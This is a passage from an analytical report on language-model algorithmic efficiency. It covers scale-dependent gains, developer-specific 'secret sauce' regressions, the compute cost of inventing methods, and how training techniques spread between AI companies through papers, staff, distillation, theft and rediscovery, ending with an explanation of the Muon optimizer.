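The transformer's loss falls faster as compute grows. To get the efficiency multiplier M, set the two losses equal and solve for the LSTM's compute divided by the transformer's:

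M ≈ 7.7 × 10^−5 × C^0.328

Here C is the transformer's compute. For a run of 10^16 FLOP, M is about 14, so an LSTM would need 1.4 × 10^17 FLOP to do as well. For a run of 10^22 FLOP, M is about 1,300. Every tenfold increase in compute multiplies the transformer's advantage by about 2.1, with no change to either architecture.

The researchers apply this reasoning to 2023, when their trend for notable models had reached about 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, and get a total gain of 3,360×. The move from LSTMs to transformers contributes a factor of 352, and a change in how developers divide compute between model size and data contributes another 3.7. In 2020, Jared Kaplan and colleagues had recommended that developers spend most of a larger compute budget on more parameters. In 2022, the team behind the Chinchilla model found that parameters and data should grow in equal proportion. At large scale, the efficiency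 lost by following the earlier advice rises with compute. Everything else, including mixture-of-experts, contributes a factor of 2.6.

Gundlach and colleagues compare gains by their logarithms because gains multiply. By this measure, the transformer accounts for 72 percent of the total, and the two scale-dependent changes together account for 88 percent. The total still falls short of 22,000× by a factor of 6.5. Better data or many small improvements that nobody has measured might explain the gap.

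The 2023 figures are uncertain because the experiments stopped at around 10^18 FLOP, and the figures assume that the same curves hold over several further orders of magnitude. If the gap between the exponents is 25 percent smaller or larger than the fits indicate, the total could range from 485× to 35,860×, even with the curves pinned to the experimental results at 10^16 FLOP. An earlier version of the paper gave 6,930×. Researchers have also spent little effort on scaling LSTMs well, and better tuning might narrow the gap. The finding that the transformer's advantage grows with compute is therefore much more reliable than any particular estimate of that advantage at 10^22 FLOP.

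### The choice of baseline and interval

When efficiency gains depend on scale, the measured yearly rate of improvement depends on the baseline model. Training compute for notable models has grown about 4.1-fold a year, and 4.1^0.328 is about 1.6. Ever larger transformers, all using identical methods, would therefore seem to become about 60 percent more efficient each year when measured against an LSTM, but no more efficient against a transformer of the same design.

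Holding compute fixed removes this apparent growth. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (2026), which uses the higher figures from the first version of the Origin paper, gives a gain of 21,400× between 2017 and 2025 with compute growing as it did historically, and 155× with compute held at 10^18 FLOP. These gains are equivalent to about 3.5× and 1.9× a year, and nearly all of the 155× comes from the switch to transformers.

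The distortion shrinks when the interval is short. Davidson (2026) makes this point in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* with a hypothetical example. A company trains a model with 10^25 FLOP in 2025 and a better one with 3 × 10^25 FLOP in 2026. The 2025 algorithms would have needed 10^26 FLOP to match the new model, so the company reports a gain of about 3.3×. Some of that gain may be due to the larger run. To check, the company can work out how well the 2026 algorithms would do with only 10^25 FLOP. If the 2025 algorithms would need 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP to match that result, the gain at constant compute is 2.5×.

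The correction is modest because compute only tripled between the two measurements. Between 2014 and 2023 it grew about a million-fold, so gains from old inventions could much more easily be mistaken for new progress. Davidson guesses that AI companies measure their progress every few months, and he wants them to publish the results because outsiders can't check. In his example, a follower using 2026 algorithms to match the 2025 model would cut its compute by a little less than 2.5×, because it would need less than 10^25 FLOP and the new algorithms would help less at that smaller scale.

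### Comparing the estimates

Several figures cluster around 3× a year. *The Price of Progress* (2025) finds that the price of running a model that reaches a given benchmark score falls 5× to 10× a year. After removing the effects of cheaper hardware and competition, it attributes about 3× a year to algorithmic progress. In 2025, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, guessed about 4×, according to *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026). There is no particular reason for a price for running open models, an executive's guess and a trend in text prediction since 2012 to match, so their agreement is less reassuring than it looks.

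Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, pools four estimates. The rates are logarithmic, so 0.92 means that efficiency multiplies by e^0.92 in a year. The price-based estimate, 1.17, gets half the weight because his model concerns the cost of running AI researchers. The other three get a sixth each: 0.99 from Ho and colleagues' 2024 paper, 0.92 from a study of image recognition, and 0.09 for the part of the Origin paper's gain that does not depend on scale. The weighted average is 0.92, or about 2.5× a year, with a range of 1.5× to 7.5×. Leaving out the scale-independent estimate and reweighting the rest would raise it to about 3×. The pool excludes the Rosetta Stone and catch-up rates, so its lower result is not evidence against them.

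For a follower trying to match an existing model, the most relevant estimates track the least compute any developer has needed to reach a given score. Their central values are about 10× to 20× a year, with very wide margins of error. Efficiency at the frontier probably improves more slowly, by several-fold a year, and an unknown part of that improvement would disappear if compute stopped growing.

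| Estimate | What is held fixed | Period | Rate per year | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues (2024) | Loss on standard texts | 2012–2023 | 2.7× (1.8× to 6.3×) | Assumes the same gain at every scale and for every developer |
| Ho and colleagues (2025), main method | Capability score across 38 benchmarks | Up to late 2025 | 6× (1× to 50×) | Depends on twelve Llama models |
| Ho and colleagues (2025), direct observation | Same score, least compute so far | Up to late 2025 | 10× (2× to 400×) | Few models at each level |
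| Scher | Intelligence Index score, least compute so far | 2023–2025 | 16× (median) or 60× (weighted) | Sensitive to outliers; omits the compute of teacher models |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Loss, relative to an LSTM, as compute grows | 2012–2023 | 2.1× | Extrapolates from very small runs |
| Forethought | Loss, relative to an LSTM, at 10^18 FLOP | 2017–2025 | 1.9× | Uses figures that the researchers later revised |
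| *The Price of Progress* | Benchmark score of open models | Up to 2025 | 3× | Infers efficiency from prices, and for running models, not training them |
| Tadepalli | Varies by source | Mostly 2012–2023, plus recent prices | 2.5× (1.5× to 7.5×) | Averages rates that measure different things |
| Epoch AI | Capability, counting post-training | Recent years | 10× (2× to 50×) | A personal judgment |

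## How much of the gain is shared between developers?

When every developer adopts a better training method, models across the field improve for a given amount of compute, and the gain appears in the data as a common trend over time. If one developer keeps the method to itself, the gain appears instead as a difference between its models and other developers' models at the same date.

Suppose developers A and B each train one model in 2023 and another in 2024, using 10^24 FLOP for each model. Each developer needs a quarter as much compute in 2024 as in 2023 to get the same result, and in both years B would need twice A's compute to match A. The shared gain is then 4× a year, and A's private advantage is 2×.

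This logic fails if A and B invent the same method independently, because the method looks shared although nothing has spread. A steady 2× advantage also has two possible explanations. A may have one old secret that never leaked, or it may keep finding new methods that each reach B after six months, since six months of progress at 4× a year is a factor of 2.

### Estimating the "secret sauce"

Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, applied this logic to 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025. Most are open-weight models from a leaderboard run by Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The researchers added proprietary models from other sources and left out reasoning models, because they had no data on the compute those models use when answering. They measured capability with MMLU-Pro,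 a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge, and calculated training compute as 6 × P × D. Their regression is:

ln(y / (1 − y)) = β_0 + β_C × log10(C) + δ_t + ν_j + ε

Here y is a model's score, corrected for guessing. The left side converts it to log-odds, a scale on which going from 90 to 95 percent is a larger step than going from 50 to 55. The slope β_C measures the effect of compute, and β_0 is a constant. The term δ_t captures shared progress and takes one value for each of three periods of nine to twelve months. The term ν_j takes one value for each of ten major developers and one for each of three groups of other developers (small, medium and large). The remainder, ε, is specific to the model.

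Dividing an effect by the slope turns it into an efficiency multiplier:

M = 10^(effect / β_C)

Ten times the compute adds 0.789 (the slope) to the log-odds, and moving from the first period to the last adds 0.692. The shared gain is therefore equivalent to multiplying compute by 10^(0.692 / 0.789), or about 7.5.

The same formula gives each developer's advantage over the small developers, which serve as the baseline:

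| Developer | Efficiency relative to small developers | Statistically distinguishable from them? |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | 61× | Yes |
| Microsoft | 60.5× | Yes |
| 01-AI | 23× | Yes |
| xAI | 13× | No |
| OpenAI | 10× | No |
| Anthropic | 9× | No |
| Alibaba (Qwen) | 7× | Yes |
| Google | 6× | Yes |
| Meta | 5× | Weakly |
| DeepSeek | 2.3× | No |

The headline difference of up to 61× is between Nvidia and a group of small developers. Among the ten major developers, the largest gap is about 27×. The estimates are least certain for the companies whose secrets matter most. For example, OpenAI's 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 0.2× to 550×, even if the slope is exactly right.

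Efficiency also varied a lot within companies. Among the major developers' models, after adjusting for developer and date, one at the 90th percentile used compute 41 times as efficiently as one at the 10th. A company with a reliable method would presumably get more consistent results, so some of the efficiency that seems to come from secret techniques may come from luck, specialization or experiments that went well.

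Mertens and colleagues conclude that, at the frontier, compute mattered far more than developers' secrets. They compare the top model of the first period, Meta's Llama 2 70B, with the top model of the last, OpenAI's GPT-4.5. The score rose from 30.2 to 84.6 percent, or by 2.5 in log-odds, while training compute rose almost 5,000-fold. Scaling added 2.9 to the log-odds, shared progress 0.7 and developer effects 0.3. GPT-4.5 was inefficient for an OpenAI model, which subtracted 1.3.

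Efficiency mattered more below the frontier. The smallest amount of compute that any major developer used to reach a score of 15 percent fell 50-fold between Google's Flan-UL2 and Nvidia's Minitron 4B. Shared progress and developer effects contributed about equally to that fall.

### How distillation, data and bad estimates create apparent secrets

Mertens and colleagues define "secret sauce" broadly enough to include good datasets and teacher models. This definition is reasonable for explaining scores, but it means a large developer effect need not come from a training method that competitors lack.

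Minitron 4B's 50-fold saving over Flan-UL2 disappears once you count the compute used to train the larger model it was made from. *Compact Language Models via Pruning and Knowledge Distillation* (Muralidharan, Sreenivas and colleagues, 2024) describes how Nvidia took a finished model with 15.6 billion parameters, removed the least important parts, and retrained the remaining 4.2 billion parameters on 94 billion tokens to imitate the original. The formula gives 2.4 × 10^21 FLOP for the retraining, which matches the figure in the regression data. But the original model had trained on 8 trillion tokens, which took about 7.5 × 10^23 FLOP. Including that, Minitron 4B needed about six times as much compute as Flan-UL2. The paper puts the saving at only 1.8× for the whole family of three models. The method was not secret either, since Nvidia published it along with the model's parameters and example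 code.

Microsoft's 60.5× probably has a similar explanation. Its best-known small models are the Phi series, and Abdin, Eldan and colleagues (2024), in *Phi-4 Technical Report*, write that the earlier Phi models largely distilled GPT-4. Phi-4 has almost the same architecture as its predecessor but beat GPT-4 on science and mathematics questions, which they credit to better data and later-stage training. *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025) goes further and argues, from experience in the field, that better data has mattered far more than most of the algorithmic improvements of recent years. A good dataset can stay secret for a long time because a competitor cannot reconstruct it from a paper. But if the dataset was generated with GPT-4, anyone who can pay for access to GPT-4 can generate a similar one.

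Errors in the compute figures are a bigger problem. The regression data use an estimate from the website LifeArchitect.ai that puts GPT-4.5 at about 4 × 10^27 FLOP. Epoch AI puts it at 6.4 × 10^25, though with low precision. Epoch AI separately estimates that OpenAI used 40,000 to 100,000 H100 chips for 90 to 165 days. At half their peak speed, those chips would perform between 1.5 × 10^26 and 7 × 10^26 operations. Even a run of 10^27 would take at least 200,000 chips, according to an Epoch AI researcher quoted in *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, an article on the news site Transformer. If these lower figures are right, frontier compute grew between 80-fold and 900-fold. With the published slope, scaling would still explain most of the improvement, roughly 60 to 90 percent.

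The check meant to guard against this problem also contains an error. When Mertens and colleagues exclude the LifeArchitect.ai estimates, the top model becomes DeepSeek-V3, at 10^25.8 FLOP. That figure counts all 671 billion of its parameters, but DeepSeek-V3 is a mixture-of-experts model, and DeepSeek-AI's *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) states that only 37 billion are active for each token. With 14.8 trillion training tokens, its compute was about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, just four times that of Llama 2 70B. Using the corrected figure, scaling explains only about a quarter of the rise in log-odds, and some form of efficiency explains the rest. The error also makes DeepSeek-V3 look 18 times less efficient than it was, so DeepSeek's place at the bottom of the table is probably wrong.

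Fine-tuned models have the opposite effect, making developers' secret techniques harder to detect in the data. The leaderboard includes 770 models built on 211 base models, and each fine-tuned model is assigned its base model's token count. A small developer who fine-tunes Llama therefore inherits Meta's efficiency without learning how Meta achieved it.

### Why the shared gain looks modest

The midpoints of the first and last periods are about 1.6 years apart, so a shared gain of 7.5× works out to about 3.5× a year. That is close to the cluster of estimates around 3× a year, but well below the 16× to 60× in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*.

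Most of that difference comes from what each method tracks. The regression measures how much the average developer improved, while the catch-up estimates follow whichever model reached a score with the least compute. That model's efficiency reflects shared progress, its developer's advantage and anything that went particularly well in that case. The same pattern appears in the regression data, where the 50-fold fall from Flan-UL2 to Minitron 4B took about a year and a half. That is about 14× a year, close to the median catch-up rate of 16×. Both rates are partly so high because they leave out the teacher models' compute.

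Reasoning models probably account for some of the rest. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) estimates that the new post-training techniques of late 2024 cut the pre-training compute needed to reach a given performance roughly tenfold. The catch-up data run until September 2025, long enough to include much of that gain, whereas Mertens and colleagues deliberately exclude it.

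The 7.5× estimate is also less reliable than it looks. The whole gain had appeared by the middle period, and the estimate for the last period is slightly lower, which is hard to reconcile with a steady spread of methods. The estimate also varies with the sample: the coefficients imply a shared gain of about 51×, or 11× a year, for the major developers' larger models, but 1.7× for their smaller models, which is statistically indistinguishable from no gain. Gains that increase with scale would produce this pattern, although a direct test for a steeper slope in later periods was inconclusive.

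### What it costs to invent a method

Keeping a method secret gives a developer a lasting lead only if competitors can't find it themselves. Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, estimated how much compute it takes to develop new methods. He catalogued 36 pre-training innovations used in DeepSeek-V3 and Meta's Llama 3, and added up the compute for all the experiments reported in the paper that introduced each one. He also recorded the speed of the hardware, since some methods need many chips but few operations.

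Most of the innovations took little compute. The transformer took about 4 × 10^19 FLOP on a single machine with eight chips. Nine of the 36 needed a negligible number of operations, often because they only rearranged a calculation without changing its result. Multi-token prediction, which trains a model to predict several upcoming tokens at once, took the most. Meta's researchers used 3.85 × 10^23 FLOP on it, less than 4 percent of the EU's 10^25 threshold. A cap set at either the compute used to train GPT-2 or eight H100 chips would still have allowed about half of the innovations.

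However, among innovations that used a significant amount of compute, the amount grew about 2.5-fold a year. If that growth continues, the median will reach 10^24 FLOP in 2028, and running the experiments will take about 1,000 H100s. That would exclude many university laboratories but not a well-funded follower.

These costs cover only published successes. They exclude failed attempts, later full-scale tests and the earlier research behind each method, so reinventing a method from scratch costs more than the catalogue suggests. A follower that hears a leader has made an approach work can skip many of the failures, provided it has the absorptive capacity to act on the hint.

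Even copying a published method takes some compute. The catalogue includes two cases in which DeepSeek ran its own experiments on a method others had introduced. For multi-token prediction, it used 1.74 × 10^23 FLOP, 45 percent of what Meta's researchers had used. For fill-in-the-middle training, in which a model learns to complete a gap in a text, it used 8.6 × 10^22 FLOP, about a third more than the original work at OpenAI. These ratios fall on either side of Mansfield's average for industrial products, which cost 65 percent as much to imitate as to develop. However, two cases are weak evidence, and DeepSeek may have tested more than it needed to.

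Only five of DeepSeek-V3's 17 catalogued innovations were DeepSeek's own. Barnett thinks even that share may be too high, because developers tend to cite their own work. In its report, DeepSeek describes the model as comparable to GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. DeepSeek apparently either matched those models without any techniques that OpenAI and Anthropic were keeping secret in 2024, or found some of them independently. The catalogue can't show which, because it covers only published innovations.

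### Which methods need scale

A follower with less compute may also find that a method doesn't work at its own scale. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (Sanderson, Foley and colleagues, 2025) calls an advance compute-independent if it brings similar gains in small and large training runs, and compute-dependent if the gain varies with the size of the run. A compute-dependent advance may even do harm in small runs.

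They estimate from published results that the largest gains, 20× to 50× for the transformer and 7× to 11× for mixture-of-experts models, are compute-dependent. The compute-independent methods they examined gave gains of less than 2× each. They then tested five methods on small versions of GPT-2, with about 50 million and 110 million parameters. For each method, they counted how many training steps it took to reach the loss that the unmodified model reached after 50,000 steps. Halving the number of steps gives a multiplier of 2.

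| Method | Classification | Multiplier at 50 million parameters | Multiplier at 110 million parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer normalization (keeps internal numbers in a manageable range) | Independent | 1.84 | 1.42 |
| Rotary position embedding (represents word order) | Independent | 1.87 | 1.35 |
| FlashAttention (moves less data within the chip) | Independent | 1.06 | 1.00 |
| All three together | Independent | 3.48 | 1.80 |
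| Multi-query attention (saves memory by sharing parts of the calculation) | Dependent | 0.67 | 0.93 |
| Sparse attention (looks back at only some earlier tokens) | Dependent | 0.52 | 0.96 |

The distinction is useful, but this experiment supports it only weakly. The two model sizes differ by little more than a factor of two, and the supposedly independent gains shrank as the model grew. The dependent methods became less harmful but still didn't help. Some of the figures also conflict. In the larger model, sparse attention ended with a lower loss than the unmodified model, which should have given it a multiplier above 1. The experiment also left out the two methods with the largest estimated gains. Gundlach and colleagues' experiments provide better evidence of scale dependence, and they conclude that algorithmic progress has helped developers with a lot of compute more than those with less.

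Some methods, such as the transformer, take little compute to invent but give most of their gains at large scale, so a follower with little compute gains less from them than the leader does. Compute-independent methods may favor the leader less, since anyone can test them with little compute. However, Sanderson and colleagues point out that a company with more chips can try many more ideas, so it may also find more of these methods.

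### How long a technical lead lasts

An efficiency advantage converts into time. If a leader is M times as efficient as a follower, and the follower's methods improve by a factor of g each year, the follower will reach the leader's present efficiency after T years:

T = ln(M) / ln(g)

If algorithmic efficiency improves 3.5× a year, a 2× advantage is worth about 7 months of progress and a 10× advantage about 22 months. At 10× a year, the same advantages are worth about 4 months and one year.

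The two largest developer effects belong to companies that were distilling bigger models, one of them another company's, so putting 61× into this formula would not reliably show that Nvidia was more than three years ahead. Comparing OpenAI with Meta is more relevant. OpenAI's estimated advantage is 2.2×, or between seven and eight months of shared progress. But if the data overstate the compute of OpenAI's models tenfold, the advantage is 22× and the lead is almost two and a half years. The regression alone can't rule out either lead. DeepSeek's success with mostly published methods makes the shorter one more plausible, at least for 2024.

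A lead in compute can last longer. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) compares a leader that increases its spending on compute exponentially with a follower whose budget stays fixed. Better hardware and algorithms improve both models, but the ratio of the leader's effective compute to the follower's keeps growing. The paper proves that the gap in performance nevertheless shrinks to zero on any measure with a ceiling, such as the percentage of questions a model answers correctly. On a measure without a ceiling, under mild conditions, the gap closes only if performance grows more slowly than log(log C), where C is effective compute. The choice of measure can therefore reverse the conclusion. A model that is right 99 percent of the time looks almost equal to one that is right 99.9 percent of the time, but it makes ten times as many mistakes, and by the usual scaling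 laws even halving the error rate takes about 90 times the compute.

The result for measures with a ceiling holds whatever the two growth rates are, as long as both developers keep improving. If leaders keep some of their methods secret, this will therefore delay followers in catching up on such measures, or in reaching any fixed level of capability, but won't stop them. A follower with half the leader's efficiency and a tenth of its compute must make up a factor of 20, which takes about 29 months at 3.5× a year or 16 months at 10×, before counting cheaper hardware. About three quarters of that delay comes from having less compute, and the rest from the leader's better methods.

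## How do techniques pass between developers, and how long does it take?

Papers, code and departing staff mostly spread training methods, which a developer can use on every model it trains from then on. Distillation, in which a developer trains its model on the answers of a rival's model, mostly copies capabilities. It doesn't show the developer how the rival trained the original, and the developer has to copy again when the rival's next model comes out. This difference matters for compute thresholds because a better method lowers the compute needed for any capability, including ones that no model has yet, whereas distillation only helps with capabilities that another developer's model already has.

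### Papers, technical reports and shared code

A research paper usually describes an idea and reports results from small training runs. A technical report, which a developer publishes alongside a finished model, is more useful to developers trying to catch up because it describes a combination of methods that worked at full scale.

Moonshot AI, a Chinese developer, based its Kimi K2 model on the design in DeepSeek's report on DeepSeek-V3. According to Moonshot's own report, *Kimi K2* (Kimi Team, 2025), both models have 61 layers, use the same attention mechanism and activate eight experts (specialized blocks of parameters) for each token. Moonshot raised the total number of experts from 256 to 384 and halved the number of attention heads, the parts of each layer that draw information from earlier tokens. DeepSeek published its report in December 2024 and Moonshot released K2 in July 2025,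 a lag of under seven months that included training K2 on 15.5 trillion tokens.

Moonshot still had to experiment. Its small runs indicated that moving from DeepSeek's ratio of total to active experts (32) to its own (48) would cut the compute needed for a given loss by a factor of 1.15, and that keeping the extra attention heads would lower the loss by about 1 percent but raise the compute needed to process long documents by 83 percent. Moonshot was refining a design that DeepSeek had already shown to work, which takes far fewer resources than starting from nothing.

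Shared code shortens the lag further. PyTorch, a free software library that most AI researchers use, includes the Muon optimizer described below, with a setting that switches between its inventor's version and Moonshot's. A small team can try the method in a few days. The developers of a family of Portuguese-language models compared Muon with their old optimizer on about 25 billion tokens, found that training was steadier with Muon, and adopted it for their full run (*Tucano 2 Cool*, 2026).

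### Staff who change employer

Researchers who move to a rival bring knowledge that papers leave out, such as which published methods failed at large scale and which settings made the others work. Such know-how made some products in Mansfield's sample expensive to imitate. They can pass it on within weeks of moving, although one person rarely knows every part of a frontier training run.

California, where many of the leading American AI companies have their headquarters, makes it easy for researchers to move between developers. Since 1872 the state has refused to enforce most non-compete clauses, which bar employees from joining a competitor, and since 2024 the ban has explicitly covered contracts signed elsewhere. Britain is less permissive, and Business Insider reported in April 2025 that Google DeepMind was holding some British staff to non-competes of up to a year. In a year, much of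 what a researcher knows can become public or obsolete.

Companies have paid very large sums for experienced staff. In June 2025 Sam Altman said that Meta had offered some OpenAI employees signing bonuses of $100 million, and Meta hired several OpenAI researchers that summer. Meta presumably wanted their talent as well as their knowledge of OpenAI's methods, so the offers set only a loose upper limit on what the methods were worth to Meta.

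Employees in California still may not take code or confidential documents with them. Elon Musk's xAI sued OpenAI in 2025, accusing it of poaching staff to get such secrets. Judge Rita Lin dismissed the case in February 2026 because xAI had not pointed to any misconduct by OpenAI, only to eight employees who had left for OpenAI at about the same time, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Beats X.AI Trade Secrets Lawsuit Over Ex-Staff, Code* (2026). xAI amended its complaint and lost again in June, this time for good. Lin ruled that asking a new hire about past work is not encouraging theft, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Again Defeats X.AI Trade Secrets Suit Over Code, Ex-Staff* (2026). Konduparty (2026) reports that OpenAI denied having or wanting xAI's secrets and said that Li, the engineer at the center of the amended complaint, had never worked at OpenAI.

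Under federal law, xAI would have had to show that OpenAI received and used the secrets. Sarah Tishler, a litigator quoted by the law firm Beck Reed Riden, said that suspicious timing and even downloaded files are not enough on their own. That standard is hard to meet when the secret is a training method, because outsiders can learn little from a finished model about how it was trained. The rulings leave companies fairly free to hire people who know trade secrets, though it is still illegal to hand those secrets over.

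### Distillation

Distillation requires only access to a rival's model, which the rival usually sells. A follower can train its own model on the rival model's answers. It can also use the rival's model to write practice tasks or to grade its own model's attempts in reinforcement learning.

In February 2026 two American developers accused Chinese companies of doing this on a large scale. OpenAI went first, in a memo to the House select committee on competition with China. It accused DeepSeek of "ongoing efforts to free-ride" on American laboratories' work and said it had detected new methods of evading its defenses, according to a Bloomberg story in the Taipei Times (2026). It also alleged that DeepSeek employees had written code to collect the outputs of American models automatically and had used third-party services to hide the source of their requests. DeepSeek and its parent company, High-Flyer,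 did not immediately respond to requests for comment, according to a Reuters account carried by The News International.

Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), published eleven days later, gives more detail. It alleges that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Anthropic's Claude models, which Anthropic doesn't sell in China. It attributes over 13 million exchanges to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek. Most of the prompts asked Claude to reason, write code or use software tools. Some asked it to write out, step by step, the reasoning behind an answer it had already given, which would make good training data for a reasoning model.

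DeepSeek had responded to an earlier version of the charge in September 2025, in its *Nature* paper on the reasoning model R1. The company said the web pages used to train R1's base model contained many answers written by OpenAI's models, but that it had not deliberately trained on synthetic data from OpenAI. That response doesn't address the 2026 allegations, which concern later conduct.

The accusations soon became widely accepted in Washington. In April, Mahmood, of the America First Policy Institute, told the House committee that all the major American AI companies had accused Chinese firms of distillation. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, made a similar complaint in a White House memo that month. According to ASIS International's summary, he warned that distillation lets foreign companies release products that appear to perform comparably on selected benchmarks at a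 fraction of the cost.

Anthropic's evidence about who sent the requests looks fairly strong. Anthropic cites internet addresses, payment methods and account data that matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff, though it has not published the underlying records. Its evidence about how much the followers' models improved is much weaker, and it gives no measurement of the benefit. Anthropic infers that their rapid progress depends "in significant part" on American models and presents this as a reason to keep restricting chip exports, a policy it already supported.

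If each of Moonshot's 3.4 million exchanges yielded 5,000 tokens, which is a guess, the total would be 17 billion tokens, or about 0.1 percent of the 15.5 trillion on which Moonshot pre-trained K2. Distillation on this scale cannot replace pre-training, but it can supply data for the later stages of training, where a small amount of well-chosen data makes a large difference. Most of the skills that Anthropic lists are taught in those stages.

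Distillation is still the fastest route. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's distillation campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours. But MiniMax would have learned little about how Anthropic had trained the model, and would need another model to distill if Anthropic cut off its access.

### Theft and leaks

A thief can take anything from a description of a method to a complete model. In January 2026 a federal jury in San Francisco convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of economic espionage and stealing trade secrets for copying confidential files about the chips and software in Google's AI supercomputers. The New York Times reported in 2024 that a hacker had got into an internal OpenAI forum in early 2023 and taken details from employees' discussions of the company's technology, but had not reached the systems where OpenAI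 builds its models.

Neither case shows how long a stolen method takes to reach a rival's training run. Companies that benefit from theft have good reason to hide it, so theft could be shortening some lags without appearing in the published record. Stealing a model's parameters would be the extreme case, because the thief would gain the model's capabilities immediately, without using any training compute.

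### Independent rediscovery

Developers who face the same bottleneck often find the same solution. In May 2023 Google researchers published grouped-query attention, a way of saving memory. The Technology Innovation Institute (TII) in Abu Dhabi had started training its Falcon-40B model in December 2022 with an equivalent technique, which TII describes in the model's documentation as an "internal variant" of an older method. By the usual way of counting, TII adopted the technique five months before anyone disclosed it.

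Moonshot found that the Muon optimizer worked poorly in longer training runs unless it also shrank the parameters slightly at every step, a standard technique called weight decay. *Muon is Scalable for LLM Training* (Liu, Su and colleagues, 2025) acknowledges that other researchers made the same fix at about the same time, and that two more groups worked on a related problem with the size of the updates.

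Secrecy does not slow independent rediscovery. It is probably most common for small improvements to public methods, where many people are working on the same problem with the same tools, and rarer for something as unusual as the transformer.

### How long six techniques took

The lags are easiest to trace for techniques that developers describe in their reports. Six of them save quite different things:

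- Compute-optimal scaling, from DeepMind's Chinchilla paper, divides a compute budget better between model size and training data. Chinchilla had a quarter as many parameters as DeepMind's earlier Gopher and used about the same compute, but it performed better.
- Mixture of experts cuts the compute spent on each token. Kimi K2 has 1.04 trillion parameters but activates only 32.6 billion at a time, so its training compute is close to that of a model one thirtieth its size.
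- Grouped-query attention saves memory when a model is in use. A transformer stores a set of numbers about every earlier token for each attention head, and this technique lets several heads share one set.
- Multi-head latent attention compresses the same stored numbers instead. DeepSeek reported that its first model with the technique needed 93 percent less of this memory than its previous model.
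- FP8 training represents many of the numbers in a calculation with 8 bits instead of 16. An H100 chip can perform about twice as many such operations per second.
- Muon is an optimizer that reaches a given loss in fewer training steps.

Of these techniques, only compute-optimal scaling, mixture of experts and Muon substantially reduce the training FLOP needed for a given capability. The attention techniques mainly reduce the cost of running models. FP8 lowers the cost of each operation but not the number of operations needed, so, like better hardware, it pushes developers' compute totals toward a threshold.

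The table includes only uses in transformer models with at least 30 billion parameters. The figures in brackets are months since the technique was first disclosed. Other developers may have used a technique earlier than those listed.

| Technique | First disclosure | First known large-scale use | Second developer | Third developer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute-optimal scaling | DeepMind, March 2022 | DeepMind, Chinchilla, March 2022 (0) | Meta, LLaMA, February 2023 (11) | Bloomberg, BloombergGPT, March 2023 (12) |
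| Grouped-query attention | Google, May 2023 | TII, Falcon-40B, in training from December 2022 (−5) | Meta, Llama 2, July 2023 (2) | 01.AI, Yi-34B, November 2023 (6) |
| Mixture of experts | Google, January 2017 | Google, GShard, June 2020 (41) | Beijing Academy of AI, Wu Dao 2.0, June 2021 (53) | Meta, research model, December 2021 (59) |
| Multi-head latent attention | DeepSeek, May 2024 | DeepSeek-V2, May 2024 (0) | Moonshot, Kimi K2, July 2025 (14) | Meituan, LongCat-Flash, September 2025 (16) |
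| FP8 training | Nvidia, Arm and Intel, September 2022 | Inflection AI, Inflection-2, November 2023 (14) | DeepSeek-V3, December 2024 (27) | Meta, Llama 4, April 2025 (31) |
| Muon | Keller Jordan, October 2024 | Moonshot, Kimi K2, July 2025 (9) | Zhipu AI, GLM-4.5, July 2025 (9) | DeepSeek-V4, April 2026 (18) |

The median lag is about 12 months for the second developer and 17 for the third. The first figure is close to Mansfield's finding that rivals learn the details of a new product within about a year, but the match is weak evidence because the sample has only six techniques, all of them successful.

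The range is more informative than the median. Compute-optimal scaling required no new software, only a different choice of model size, and Meta and Bloomberg had both released models based on it within a year. Mixture of experts took more than four years to reach a second developer. Splitting a model into experts creates heavy traffic between chips, and early versions were prone to unstable training and to sending most tokens to a few experts. FP8 required chips that supported it, and developers then had to work out which calculations could use the lower precision. Inflection said in 2023 that it had trained in FP8 but gave few details, and DeepSeek's report explained how to do it a year later.

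### Muon, from a speed contest to trillion-parameter models

Muon is the best-documented of the six because people developed it in public from the start. For years nearly everyone trained language models with the optimizer AdamW, which adjusts the step size for each parameter separately. But most parameters sit in large matrices, and a few directions, or patterns of change across the whole matrix, tend to dominate AdamW's updates to a matrix. Muon evens out the directions so that the model also learns from the weaker ones.

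It first averages recent gradients (the directions of change that would reduce the error) into a matrix M. Any matrix can be written as a product of three others:

M = U S Vᵀ

U and V describe the directions, and S lists their strengths, called singular values. Muon replaces M with approximately U Vᵀ, which keeps the directions and makes their strengths roughly equal. Computing U and V exactly would be too slow. Instead, Muon scales M so that no strength exceeds 1 and then applies a polynomial five times, which changes each strength s as follows:

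s → 3.4445s − 4.7750s³ + 2.0315s⁵

A direction with strength 0.01 goes to 0.034, 0.12, 0.40, 1.09 and finally 0.70. A direction that starts at 1 also ends at 0.70. The result doesn't settle at exactly 1, but this does no apparent harm. Chips can do the calculation quickly because it consists entirely of matrix multiplications.

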